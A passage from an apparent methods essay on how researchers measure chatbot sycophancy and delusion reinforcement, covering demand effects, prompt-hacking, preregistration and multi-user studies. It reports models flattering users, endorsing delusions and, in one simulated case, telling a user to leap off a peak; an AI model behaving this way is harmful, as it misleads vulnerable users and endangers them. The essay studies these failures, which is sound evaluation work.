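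Small changes in the scores are less trustworthy. GPT-5.2's average risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after the first 50 turns, and a coder who expected that model to use the history well could easily have contributed to the drop. The larger rise in the safety scores of Claude and GPT-5.2 is harder to attribute to expectation. Nicholls and colleagues say that no earlier work had found models becoming safer as such a conversation got longer, so a coder who relied on that literature would have expected the reverse. However, the coders had seen pilot answers and may have formed new expectations from them.

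The study also includes an accidental test of what happens when a model learns that it is in an experiment. A late probe told each model about the test and asked it to assess its earlier replies. GPT-4o defended them. Gemini, which had just scored badly, admitted that it had reinforced and systematized Lee's delusions, so it could evidently identify the problem when asked a different question. Because the probe both disclosed the test and asked for criticism, it is impossible to tell which made the difference.

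### People who know the hypothesis

Orne's concern may be exaggerated, at least for online survey participants. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected. In one experiment, people chose between news articles labeled with randomly assigned outlets, such as Fox News or MSNBC. Some participants received no hint, some read that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their party, and some read that the researchers expected the opposite.

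Mummolo and Peterson measured whether the information changed the effect of the experiment itself:

D = (treatment − control, hypothesis stated) − (treatment − control, hypothesis not stated)

If participants try to help the researcher, D should move in the direction of the stated hypothesis, but on average it did not. Even offering participants 25 cents to answer as the researchers hoped changed the results only in some cases and had no detectable effect overall. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) also gave participants deliberate cues, in 11 classic economics tasks. Their estimated bounds on the effect averaged a modest 0.13 standard deviations.

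One objection is the title of a 2019 post on a statistics blog, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*. Mummolo and Peterson's own checks partly support it. Without any information, 33% of participants could pick the right hypothesis from a short list. Stating the hypothesis plainly raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points in the first two surveys, so many participants still got it wrong minutes after reading it.

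Whether the finding carries over to models depends on why participants did not help. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, summarizes a framework in which a participant must know the hypothesis, want to comply, and have a strategy for doing so. Models probably meet each condition more easily than people do. A stated hypothesis stays in the context window. Training has already rewarded agreement, so a model needs no payment to comply. A model trained on accounts of Asch's experiment has also learned how a conforming participant behaves.

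Mummolo and Peterson also studied a different setting, surveys that people complete alone. They note that theorists consider demand effects least likely in automated experiments. A researcher who has chatted with a model for months is much more like an experimenter who talks to subjects in person, because she reacts to every answer.

Such reactions can change results, as one of Orne's lie-detector studies shows. He told some volunteers that only habitual liars could fool the machine, and others that only intelligent, mature people could. The first group wanted to be caught, and the second wanted to avoid it. On the first round, the machine detected both groups about equally well. The experimenter then told volunteers at random that the machine had or had not caught them. On the second round, the volunteers in both groups who had heard what they hoped to hear became harder to detect, an effect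 that a study with only one round would have missed.

The survey results therefore offer little reassurance about long chats with a model. But not every model complied with every hypothesis in Bose's results. The Llama models ignored the name, and sunk cost never appeared. Researchers have to test for demand effects with the model and behavior they are studying.

A researcher can use Mummolo and Peterson's formula to test whether the model responds to her expectations, with her own history as the treatment and no history as the control. Suppose the history makes the model side with her 10 percentage points more often, and 18 points more often when a sentence in the prompt adds that she expects this effect. D, the difference between the two increases, is then 8 points, which suggests that the model responds to her expectations and that subtler hints might have contributed to the original 10.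 She should also try a sentence that states the opposite expectation.

Even if D is close to zero, she can't be sure. Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey a study's purpose without being obvious, and that people who become fully aware of the purpose may lean the other way to be honest. A model might similarly become blunter when a prompt mentions sycophancy but still respond to subtler hints.

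### Remedies and their limits

Writing all the user's messages in advance prevents a researcher from adapting them to the replies. Her expectations can still influence the script, but readers can inspect it. The script fails when a reply makes the next message senseless, for example if Lee thanks the model for believing him just after it has refused to. It may also look artificial. *EvalDetectBench* includes a question about whether a conversation has informal phrasing and "reactive follow-ups", and a fixed script lacks the latter. A compromise is to write rules in advance instead of messages, such as letting Lee return to a rejected idea no more than twice.

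Another option is to have someone who does not know the hypothesis play the user, so that they don't steer the conversation toward the result the researcher wants. But Orne thought it inconceivable that people in an experiment would form no idea of its purpose, and an actor playing a lonely man who confides in a chatbot will probably guess what the study is about. A similar problem arises if a language model plays the user, because its instructions describe the character and its training data may include studies like this one. In a study of the researcher's own account, no one can replace the researcher, because anyone else would produce a different history.

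Neutral wording helps, but it is hard to know which wording is neutral. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, list neutral instructions and low experimenter demand among the established principles for experiments with people. In their tests of four models, just replacing open-ended answers with multiple choice significantly changed the results in about half of the behavioral games.

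Blind rating is the easiest remedy to add. The researcher can shuffle the answers, remove names and formatting, and give them to raters who know neither the hypothesis nor the conditions. The raters should also guess which condition each answer came from. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed, and readers can take that into account. But as in the memory trial, removing every personal detail could also remove the behavior under study.

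Orne proposed what he called quasi-controls, in which the researcher asks people to work out the purpose of the study. The aim is to identify the demand characteristics rather than remove them. The simplest version is an interview afterwards. Tabach, for instance, ended an experiment on AI-assisted writing by asking participants what they thought it was about, and none guessed correctly. Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which the participant pretends not to have guessed and the experimenter is glad to believe it. He advised starting with an open question and refusing to accept "I don't know".

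In another version, which Orne called the pre-experimental inquiry, people see the whole procedure without taking part, then say what they think the researcher wants to prove and how they would have behaved. If their descriptions match what real participants did, the cues alone might explain the result, though Orne calls this an approximation rather than a proof.

A researcher can adapt Orne's method to chatbots by showing her history and probes to a separate model and asking what the study seems to test and what result the researcher expects. Orne wanted people from the same population as the real participants, so the closest equivalent is a fresh copy of the tested model. This is an unusually good match because the copy is identical and takes no part in the experiment. It is still useful to ask a different model as well, because the tested one may poorly describe cues that affect its answers.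 However, the question reveals that there is a study, so a correct guess shows only that the cues are detectable.

Orne also used simulators, people who could not be hypnotized and were told to pretend that they were, in front of an experimenter who did not know who was pretending. The researcher can run an equivalent test by taking a copy of the model with no history and telling it to answer as though it had talked to a close, admiring user for months. If its answers match those the model gives after the researcher's real history, the model may be producing a stock idea of familiarity instead of using anything particular to her.

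The guesses are more informative when she compares them with the results. In Orne's first study of demand characteristics, the effect appeared only in volunteers who could state the hypothesis. A researcher with 20 probes could ask fresh copies of the model about each one separately, then sort the probes by whether the copies guessed their purpose. If her history changes the answers equally in both groups, demand characteristics are an unlikely explanation. If it changes only the answers to probes whose purpose the copies guessed, demand characteristics become a serious possibility, although those probes may also give the model the clearest opportunity to flatter her.

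## Overfitting to one profile or transcript

Even if a researcher hides her expectations from both the model and the raters, her conclusion may be true only of the user she studied. She may also keep adjusting a profile or the wording of her probes until the behavior she expects appears. Both mistakes are overfitting, but they need different remedies. Adding users would expose a conclusion that fits only one person, but it may not expose a prompt tuned to one model's quirks, because that prompt can give misleading results for every user.

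### Why more probes cannot replace more users

Suppose a researcher gives a model her own history followed by 100 probes and scores each answer for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average is 60, and she wants to know how far this might be from the average for all users.

Her figure could be off because of the probes she happened to choose, or because she is an unusual user. If a study has U randomly chosen users, and each gets a separate random set of n probes, the variance of the average is

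Var(mean) = σ²_user/U + σ²_item/(U·n)

Here σ_user is the standard deviation of users' true averages, and σ_item is the standard deviation of one user's answers to different probes. The square root of the variance is the standard error, roughly how far such a study's estimate typically is from the true average.

Suppose σ_user is 15 points and σ_item is 40. With one user and 100 probes, the probes contribute 40²/100 = 16 to the variance, which gives a standard error of 4. The researcher would get about the same standard error from her own data, because they vary only between probes, and she would conclude that the true average probably lies between 52 and 68. Differences between users add 15² = 225, which raises the variance to 241 and the standard error to about 15.5, so the range should be about 30 to 90.

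| Users | Probes per user | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.3 |
| 38 | 100 | 3,800 | 2.5 |

Going from 100 probes to 10,000 barely reduces the error, because whatever is unusual about this user affects all of her answers and does not average out. Similarly, measuring one person's height 10,000 times is a poor way to estimate a country's average height. Spreading the original 100 answers over 100 users would cut the error by almost three quarters. The last row uses 38 users, as Jain and colleagues did.

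The researcher cannot estimate σ_user from her own data, because measuring differences between users requires at least two of them. She has to get the figure from studies of many users. If σ_user were 3 points, her standard error would be 5, and studying one person would be nearly good enough. If she only wants to know how the model treats her, σ_user does not matter and the correct standard error is 4.

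The formula slightly understates the standard error of ordinary studies. These tend to give every user the same probes, so any peculiarity of the probes affects all of them. In the worst case, the standard error for 38 users would be 4.7 instead of 2.5.

A study can also draw many conversations from few people. *DelusionEval* took its 589 histories from 18 participants, who supplied between 3 and 99 excerpts each. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew random participants and then random conversations from each, which avoids treating 99 excerpts from one person as 99 independent cases. They also reran their main comparisons 18 times, leaving out a different participant each time, and none changed direction.

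This shows that no single participant produced those results, but some of the results still depend on very few people. GPT-5.4 discouraged violence or self-harm 41 percentage points more often than GPT-4o (95% range 25 to 54), but that comparison included only six participants. Leaving people out also cannot show how the models would respond to users unlike any of the 18, all of whom had reported psychological harm.

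### Adjusting the prompt until it works

In p-hacking, a researcher tries different ways of analyzing data until one gives a statistically significant result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, cite the case of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell, which produced famous findings about plate sizes and snacking. Investigators found that the laboratory had often split and reanalyzed its data until it found a result, and eighteen of its papers were retracted.

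A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is nothing to find. If a researcher makes ten independent tries, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Ten rewordings of one probe are not fully independent, so the real figure would usually be lower. But rewording a probe takes seconds, and most people would try more if the tenth failed.

*Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025) describes the same practice with language models, where researchers change the prompt instead of the statistics, and coins the term PARKing for it, short for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". The paper addresses researchers who use models to analyze data, and it advises against most such use. Someone who studies how a model treats its users can't avoid using the model, but she can follow the paper's recommendation to record every prompt she tried.

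Prompt-hacking can be harder to detect than p-hacking. A p-hacked result that comes from chance will probably disappear when somebody collects new data. Thomas and colleagues point out that a tuned prompt may appear reproducible, because anyone who runs it on the same model will get similar answers. The prompt does bring out the behavior, so running it another thousand times only makes the result look more solid, but it is a mistake to present that behavior as typical of the model.

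Almost all researchers who design such studies try out prompts first, as Nicholls and colleagues did with their probes for Lee. This is legitimate when the researcher is checking whether the model understands the question or whether the answers fit the scoring scale, but it becomes a problem when she chooses probes because they give the expected result. Suppose she tries 40 probes with memory on and off and keeps the 20 that show the largest effect. Those 20 will show an effect in the pilot answers even if memory does nothing. Collecting new answers to the same 20 removes the part due to chance, but if memory does affect some probes, those 20 will still overstate its effect across all 40.

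*DelusionEval* suggests how large such selection effects can be. Its researchers deliberately looked for excerpts in which a chatbot clearly showed the delusional behaviors they wanted to test. The rate of these behaviors was 86% in the original excerpts. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but its rate was 50% when the researchers gave it the same histories again. They expected a drop because they had picked harmful conversations, though they add that the original app's instructions or memory may also have contributed. A researcher who replays her most flattering exchange with ChatGPT should likewise expect less flattery the second time.

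### One model and two kinds of invented user

Two tests from the summer of 2025 came to nearly opposite conclusions about Claude 4 Sonnet. One was Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, it runs 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, in which Kimi K2 plays the user and GPT-5 grades the replies. On the final safety score, which runs from 0 to 100, GPT-5 scored 87 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Claude 4 Sonnet scored below GPT-4o, which surprised a researcher at OpenAI.

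In the other test, Tim Hua had Grok-4 play nine users with worsening symptoms of psychosis. Each user sent 12 messages to each of eleven models, and Grok-4 also graded the replies. One user was Jessica, a recently divorced data analyst who notices odd patterns in prime numbers. By the end, she plans to sell her house to fund her research while her children try to intervene. Claude 4 Sonnet did well and firmly told some of the users to get help, while GPT-4o often played along.

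Hua's explanation is that the two tests simulated different people. Spiral-Bench's user is a "seeker", whom *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) describes as open-minded, curious and suggestible. Hua's users had generally been through something bad, such as a divorce or job loss, and had lost touch with friends and family. Claude 4 Sonnet may have recognized that Jessica was in trouble but treated the seeker as someone with interesting ideas.

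Hua made two quick checks to see why the two tests disagreed. Using Kimi K2 instead of Grok-4 to play the distressed users did not seem to change the results, so the choice of actor was probably not the cause. Hua also pasted messages from both tests into Claude's website. Only the Spiral-Bench messages got wild replies there, which suggests that neither the scoring nor the use of the API caused the disagreement.

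These checks suggest that the user's messages made the difference, but they don't show which feature of the messages mattered. In *AI Craziness Notes*, a blog post comparing the tests, thezvi favors another explanation, that Claude 4 Sonnet got carried away by particular themes while GPT-4o would reinforce almost anything. Paech similarly thought that Claude was especially inclined toward mystical stories. The two tests differed in both the user's distress and the topics, so either explanation could be right. A researcher could test this by making Spiral-Bench's seeker recently divorced and removing Jessica's divorce, without changing either user's theories.

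The scoring may still have added to the gap. thezvi notes that Spiral-Bench automatically counts claims of AI consciousness as risky. A model could lose points for treating the consciousness of language models as an open question, which many philosophers would consider reasonable.

Even with a fixed character, results can depend on how well somebody plays it. In *SPINE* (2026), a simulated user who is wrong about something argues with a model for up to 25 turns. Users who adapted to the model's replies and had a wider range of tactics exposed more failures than fixed scripts did. The models kept giving in after the fifth turn, so a short test would have missed many failures. The failure rate in such a test therefore depends partly on the skill and patience of whoever plays the user. A researcher who plays the part might be much more or less persuasive than the people she means to represent.

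### How later models have done

The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, did not test Claude 4 Sonnet, but it tested later Claude models on the histories of its 18 real users. The table gives the percentage of replies that endorsed a delusion and, in separate conversations where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the percentage that discouraged self-harm.

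| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed delusions less than half as often as GPT-4o, whereas their companies' models ranked in the opposite order on Spiral-Bench a year earlier. But Sonnet 4.6 was no better than GPT-4o at discouraging self-harm, and Grok 4.20, the worst model on delusions, did somewhat better than both. The self-harm figures come from only six participants, so small differences between models mean little.

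Newer models are not reliably safer. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed more delusional behavior than the older GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-5.4 showed much less than all three. Most of the models in the table already have successors, so these results will become outdated too.

### What one case can prove

Researchers often defend a single transcript by saying that they only want to show that something can happen. One case is enough for that, as it was with Weinberg's self-censorship. When one of Hua's simulated users planned to leap off a peak to see if he could fly, DeepSeek-v3 told him to leap. Searching for the worst case is legitimate for this purpose. Hua chose the personas partly because they could bring out bad behavior, which is normal in red-teaming, where testers try to make a system fail so that its developers can fix it.

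An existence claim of this kind is secure but often not very informative. A persistent user can get many models to write almost anything, so readers need to know how hard the researcher tried. A dangerous answer in the first conversation is much more worrying than one in the thousandth. The same model may also behave differently in other conversations. When a user in another of Hua's conversations vowed to stop eating and drinking, DeepSeek-v3 urged them to drink and rest.

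Not finding a behavior proves much less than finding it. If a researcher runs 30 independent conversations and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, because a model that fails 10% of the time has a 4% chance of showing no failures in 30 conversations.

People usually care about claims that a behavior exists because of what they imply about its frequency, but a single transcript is consistent with very different frequencies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* cites a figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. If one in 100,000 of them received a dangerous answer in a given week, that would be 8,000 people. At one in 1,000, it would be 800,000.

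A more ambitious claim is that a failure reflects the model and not the scenario. The study of Lee seems to support this, because two of its five models coped well with the same transcript that led the other three astray. The transcript therefore didn't make failure inevitable. But each model's score for a given user can be thought of as a sum:

score = overall average + model + user + (model × user) + chance

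The "model" part is how a model behaves with users in general, the "user" part is how much a particular user brings out the behavior in all models, and the "model × user" part is how a particular model reacts to that user. Giving every model the same transcript cancels the "user" part when comparing them, but leaves the "model × user" part. With only one user, a researcher can't tell whether a model is generally unsafe or just reacts badly to that user. The opposite results for Claude 4 Sonnet suggest that the "model × user" part can be large enough to reverse a ranking.

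Some model comparisons are more consistent across users. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o with both Hua's distressed users and Spiral-Bench's seeker. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found the same ranking in the ChatGPT app, but it reused the seeker, so it didn't test a new kind of user.

The split between models that Nicholls and colleagues found with Lee has also held up fairly well. In *DelusionEval*, the later GPT and Claude models again endorsed delusions least, while Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok endorsed them more. The users were different people, and most of their histories came from GPT-4o instead of GPT-5.0. None of the exact model versions appears in both studies, so this is not a direct replication. But the similar results with different users, which a single transcript could not have shown, make it less likely that the original result depended on something peculiar to Lee.

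### Held-out profiles and other people's users

One safeguard comes from machine learning, where developers test a system on examples they did not use to build it. A researcher can write twelve user profiles, adjust her probes and scoring with six of them, and run the other six only when both are final. If the effect is 20 points with the first six and 5 with the rest, she has probably tuned the study to the first six. A researcher who studies her own archive can also hold back some months of it. Testing on those months would show whether a result depends on particular conversations, but not whether it holds for other people.

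Held-out profiles help less if the same author wrote them all. Hua's nine users had different jobs, ages and delusions, but they were all under stress. Testing on five of them and holding back four would not have revealed how Claude 4 Sonnet treats a cheerful seeker. When users resemble each other, the number that counts statistically is roughly

U / (1 + (U − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results for any two users, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are interchangeable. With nine users and a correlation of 0.5, the study has the statistical weight of only 1.8 independent users. Nine profiles by one author can be much closer to one user than to nine.

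A profile by a second author helps because that author is likely to have different ideas about what a user is like. Hua and Paech provided this check by accident, since Hua did not consult Spiral-Bench's code while designing the personas. If only one of the two tests had been run, Claude 4 Sonnet would have seemed simply safe or simply unsafe. A researcher can arrange the same check on purpose by asking a colleague to write a user profile from a one-sentence description, without seeing the researcher's own profile or results. thezvi goes further and argues that a proper benchmark needs a variety of scenarios, topics and personas.

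Publishing failed prompts lets readers judge how many prompts a researcher tried before getting a result. Kosch and Feger want researchers to document the whole process of writing a prompt, including the adjustments. A reader who knows there were ten tries can divide the usual 5% threshold by ten and require a p-value below 0.005. In the memory trial described earlier, the perfect result (0.004) would still pass, but the one with a single small reversal (0.012) would not. This correction works only if the researcher reports every try, including quick ones made before she thought of the project as a study.

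### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

To preregister a study, a researcher publishes a timestamped plan before collecting the data. This works well with human volunteers, who haven't yet answered any questions, but badly with a language model, because a researcher can try fifty prompts in private, register the one that worked, and then present the result as a new finding.

Thomas and colleagues propose registering a study for a model that nobody can use yet. The researcher refines the prompts on current models, then registers them with the analysis and a precise rule for which future models qualify. She runs the study on the first qualifying model released. She can pilot as much as she likes beforehand, because none of the piloting uses the model she will test.

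The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. The researchers assumed that none were, because the reviews predated widely available chatbots. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and said which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change the participants' diets, so the second day should have had fewer calories in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a "hack" whenever the result was at least 3 percentage points above the correct figure.

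Most hacks did not carry over to the next model. The protocol would have stopped 17 of 23 hacks in the review task (73.9%) and 32 of 44 in the diet task (72.7%). Thomas and colleagues also followed the protocol themselves, registering their plan on March 25, 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. Someone registering on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model.

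These figures may make the new model look better than it is. In the diet task, 44 of 184 usable results (24%) crossed the 3-point line. Combinations that crossed it on one model did so again on the next 27% of the time, barely above the overall rate. Thomas and colleagues note that a result would have needed to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and at most two of the 44 did. Many of the hacks were therefore probably small chance variations that might also have disappeared if the researchers had given the old model new diaries. A prompt carefully tuned to produce a large effect might carry over more often.

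The commitment is still useful, because waiting for a newer model would not alone protect against a researcher who searches again. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one combination that produced a hack. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that someone could secretly register many versions and report only the one that worked. Registries try to prevent this by flagging near-duplicates or making every plan public after a delay. The evidence is also limited to two tasks with two possible answers each, which is very different from scoring a conversation for sycophancy.

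The protocol needs some adjustment for studies of how models treat their users. Thomas and colleagues designed it for research in which a model labels data, where the correct answer doesn't depend on the model. But how much a model flatters its users can change from one release to the next. If a researcher registers a study of flattery and finds none in the new model, her prompts may have been overfitted to the old one, or the company may have fixed the problem.

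She could tell these apart by also running the old model on probes she had registered but never tried. If the old model flatters her on the untried probes and the new model does not, the model has probably changed. If neither does, she probably tuned the original probes too closely. If both do, the result is much more convincing than before, but only as a finding about her, because both models read her history.

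## What studies of many real users show

Jain and colleagues used the chat histories of 38 people. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, a university news article about the work, traces the idea to the team's "own sycophantic experiences with LLMs", much as a lone researcher would start. The team looked for research on sycophancy over long use and found none. They could have replayed their own chats to a few models and written up the results. Because they recruited other people, readers can check which of their findings one person could have reached alone.

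### Two weeks of other people's chats

Jain and colleagues built a website where, for about two weeks, students at 11 US colleges asked GPT 4.1 Mini the questions they would normally ask a chatbot. Each student had one continuous conversation, and the model received all of it before every reply. Students sent an average of 90 queries each, with a range of 14 to 277. Conversations averaged 34,416 tokens, a little longer than Lee's.

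The researchers then gave the conversations to five models and followed them with ten requests for advice. They adapted each request from a Reddit post that other users had judged to show its writer in the wrong, rewording it so that any student might have sent it. An answer counted as agreement sycophancy only if it did not hint that the student had done something wrong. GPT-4o scored the answers, and its scores matched the majority of three human raters in 81.5% of a sample of 300.

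The table shows how often each model gave such answers with no history, and by how many percentage points that rate changed when the model received either the student's conversation or a user profile derived from it.

| Model | No history | Conversation | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
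| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Gemini's rate rose from 30% to roughly 75% with a profile. The full conversations, which contained everything in the profiles and much more, had far less effect on three of the five models. The team's experience of flattery over long use was therefore a useful clue, but chat length was mostly not the problem.

The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may have contributed to the effect. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) varied the two separately. Models given extracted memories gave sycophantic answers 2.38 times as often on science questions, and 1.55 times as often on moral questions, as models given the chat itself. Rates were also higher with the memory instruction, by factors of 1.84 and 1.31 respectively, so both seem to contribute. Replacing the memories with a conversation summary of any length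 lowered the rate, so shortness alone doesn't explain the effect. It may matter that a memory feature picks out facts about the person.

Jain and colleagues' regression allows the effect of context to differ by gender and politics, so each change in the table is strictly an estimate for the eight students who were neither men nor liberals. None of the adjustments for the other students was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the type of context matters more than who the user is. With 38 people, though, the study could have detected only a large difference between groups.

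The researchers also tested conversations unrelated to the student, stringing together ChatGPT-written exchanges about facts and writing tasks until the text was as long as the student's own history. This raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, compared with 4, 12 and 25 for the real conversations. A researcher who compared only her own history with no history would have attributed to her chats an effect that came largely from having any earlier text. The four-arm design guards against this mistake. Unrelated text does not always increase sycophancy, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that technical conversations slightly lowered inappropriate agreement.

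The ten requests suited any student, so the study can't show whether a history, like the short profiles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, has more influence when it belongs to the person asking.

One careful person could have produced a version of the table. She would probably have found that her profile had a large effect with Gemini and little or none with GPT 5.1. She would not have known whether other people's profiles had similar effects, but she would have learned that the choice of model and the form of the history both matter.

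### A finding that needs more than one user

The results on perspective sycophancy, by contrast, come from comparing users with one another. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies that the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, once with a student's conversation in context and once without. The student saw the two explanations in random order and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each matched their own views.

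On average, the conversation made no significant difference. Jain and colleagues also asked the models to guess each student's politics and asked the students to grade the guesses. GPT 4.1 Mini's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students and Claude's for 45%. When the guess was very accurate, however, explanations written with the conversation matched the student's views more closely, by a quarter to half a point, than when the model declined to guess.

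A student studying their own chat history would have found no mirroring if they had asked only about statistics homework, but might have found plenty if they had argued about immigration for two weeks. In either case, they could have reported the result as a fact about the model. A single history is only one data point, and it takes many users to show how mirroring varies with what they discuss and for how long.

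The line shows only an association, because nobody assigned students to reveal their politics. Students who revealed them may also have held views that are easier to write for. A researcher could test the cause directly by deleting the political messages from a history before replaying it, and she could do this alone with her own archive.

### Eight hundred personal accounts

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users log in to their own accounts, paste 13 prepared questions into the chatbot and copy back the answers. Nine of the questions each asked for five recommendations, for things like haircuts, films or restaurants. The researchers also put the questions repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through an API, with no information about any user.

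The API gave much more uniform answers than people's own accounts did. It recommended Tesla in 93% of answers about companies and Patagonia in 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in people's accounts. Real accounts gave all four possible answers to one multiple-choice question about medicine, including some that the API never gave. Tests run without personalization can therefore make a model look more consistent than it is for its users.

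Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to personalization, but their comparison is also between apps and APIs. As described earlier, the two can give different answers even with chat history and memory switched off. Having the same 800 people ask each question again with personalization off would have shown how much of the variety came from their histories.

*Personalization Double Binds*, a companion paper by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues on the same accounts, makes some comparisons within the apps, where the channel is the same for everyone. Men and women got distinctly different haircut recommendations, so some information about gender was reaching the models. Otherwise the researchers found little personalization by race or gender. For example, ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people.

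Some answers that looked personal probably weren't. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, two of whom identified as queer men. If one of those two had been studying his own account, he might well have concluded that ChatGPT had inferred his sexuality from his chats. The other 58 recommendations make that explanation much less likely.

Researchers are also unusual users of these products. Wang and colleagues found that 68% of active ChatGPT users did not know it had a memory feature. Somebody who studies personalization knows about the feature, checks what ChatGPT has stored, and perhaps words her messages accordingly.

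The field study also tested imitations of real accounts. Answers usually varied less than they did across real accounts when a stranger's conversation was placed before the question, and tended to vary more when a written description of a user was used instead. Researchers who rely on hand-written profiles may therefore overestimate how much answers differ between real people. The imitations still revealed a problem with ordinary benchmarks, because a model's score on a standard knowledge test varied across ten imitated users by about as much as the 3.7 points that separated the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard.

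### What ChatGPT had stored about 80 people

Jain and colleagues had to make their own profiles. Dash and colleagues studied the commercial equivalent, the 2,050 saved memories in the ChatGPT records of 80 people. They found that almost none of the entries followed a request from the user, but they identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", which would miss requests phrased differently.

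The entries came from only 65 of the 80 donors, an average of about 32 each. In the conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, it did so about once in every 11 exchanges. 28% of the entries counted as personal data under European law. Only 7% fell into the law's specially protected categories, which include health, but more than half of the donors with memories had at least one such entry.

The conversations directly supported 84% of the entries. An outside reader can't easily tell whether the rest were good or bad guesses, but the person described usually can, which is an advantage of studying one's own account.

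These memories are the kind of text that had the largest effect on Gemini and Claude in the student study. But Dash and colleagues did not test how the memories changed ChatGPT's answers, and the students' profiles did not come from ChatGPT. Donors could help test this by sharing their memories and also running a set of probes on their own accounts, with memory on and off.

### The missing control

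The five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues shows most clearly what a self-experimenter can get wrong about her own experience. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 992 participants a chatbot that had summaries of past sessions, a questionnaire-based profile or no personal information.

A researcher who thinks memory creates closeness might turn on a chatbot's memory, talk to it about her relationships every day, and rate how close she feels to it. If her ratings had gone up by Friday, her diary would be consistent with her theory.

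In the experiment, closeness rose by about 0.18 points a session for people whose chatbot had the summaries. It also rose by 0.15 points a session for people whose chatbot started afresh each day. From the first session to the fifth, that gives

effect of memory = rise with memory − rise without memory = 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12

Given the published standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.1 to +0.35, so memory may have added nothing. Participants noticed the personalization and rated those chatbots as much more personalized, but felt no closer to them. The researcher keeping a diary can observe only the 0.72 figure.

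She can't easily supply the 0.60 herself. She can reset a copy of the model to how it was on Monday, but if she spends a second week with memory off, she begins it having already confided in a chatbot for five days. To learn how memory affects a user's feelings, rather than a model's answers, she needs other people.

Even with a control group, researchers need to be careful in identifying what differed between the groups. After the first session, participants with the memory chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than the control group, although the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may be due to its instructions on how to personalize, which the control chatbot did not receive. The same could happen when someone switches on memory in a commercial app, if the company adds instructions along with it.

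Participants in all groups of the experiment reported that their conversations were becoming more intimate at similar rates, but the number of personal details in their messages grew faster in the memory group, by about 0.25 a session compared with 0.16. A diary would probably miss this difference. The result was exploratory and wasn't corrected for the number of tests, so it needs repeating. If it holds, a researcher should count the personal details in her logs instead of relying on her sense of how much she disclosed.

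The same kind of mistake is possible when a company trains a model on people's preferences. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 people from 52 countries to compare four models without knowing which was which. Participants chose the opening answer of a model tuned partly on their own ratings from two years before 31.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a model tuned on everybody's pooled ratings and 22.0% for the untuned model. Most of the gain therefore had nothing to do with the individual, though a participant who knew about the tuning might have concluded that the model suited her in particular. Both tuned models also flattered people more than the untuned one.

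A five-day study with assigned topics cannot rule out that memory matters after five months. The topics also changed daily, which may explain some of the rise in closeness.

### Simulated users as a third option

Recruiting people is slow and expensive. Jain and colleagues paid each student $75. At the rates Akbulut and colleagues report, their daily sessions and bonuses cost about $47,000. Many researchers therefore have a language model play the user, as Hua and Paech did in their tests of delusional conversations. Simulated users are much cheaper and can repeat the same conversation with every model. In 2026, several groups tested whether they behave like people.

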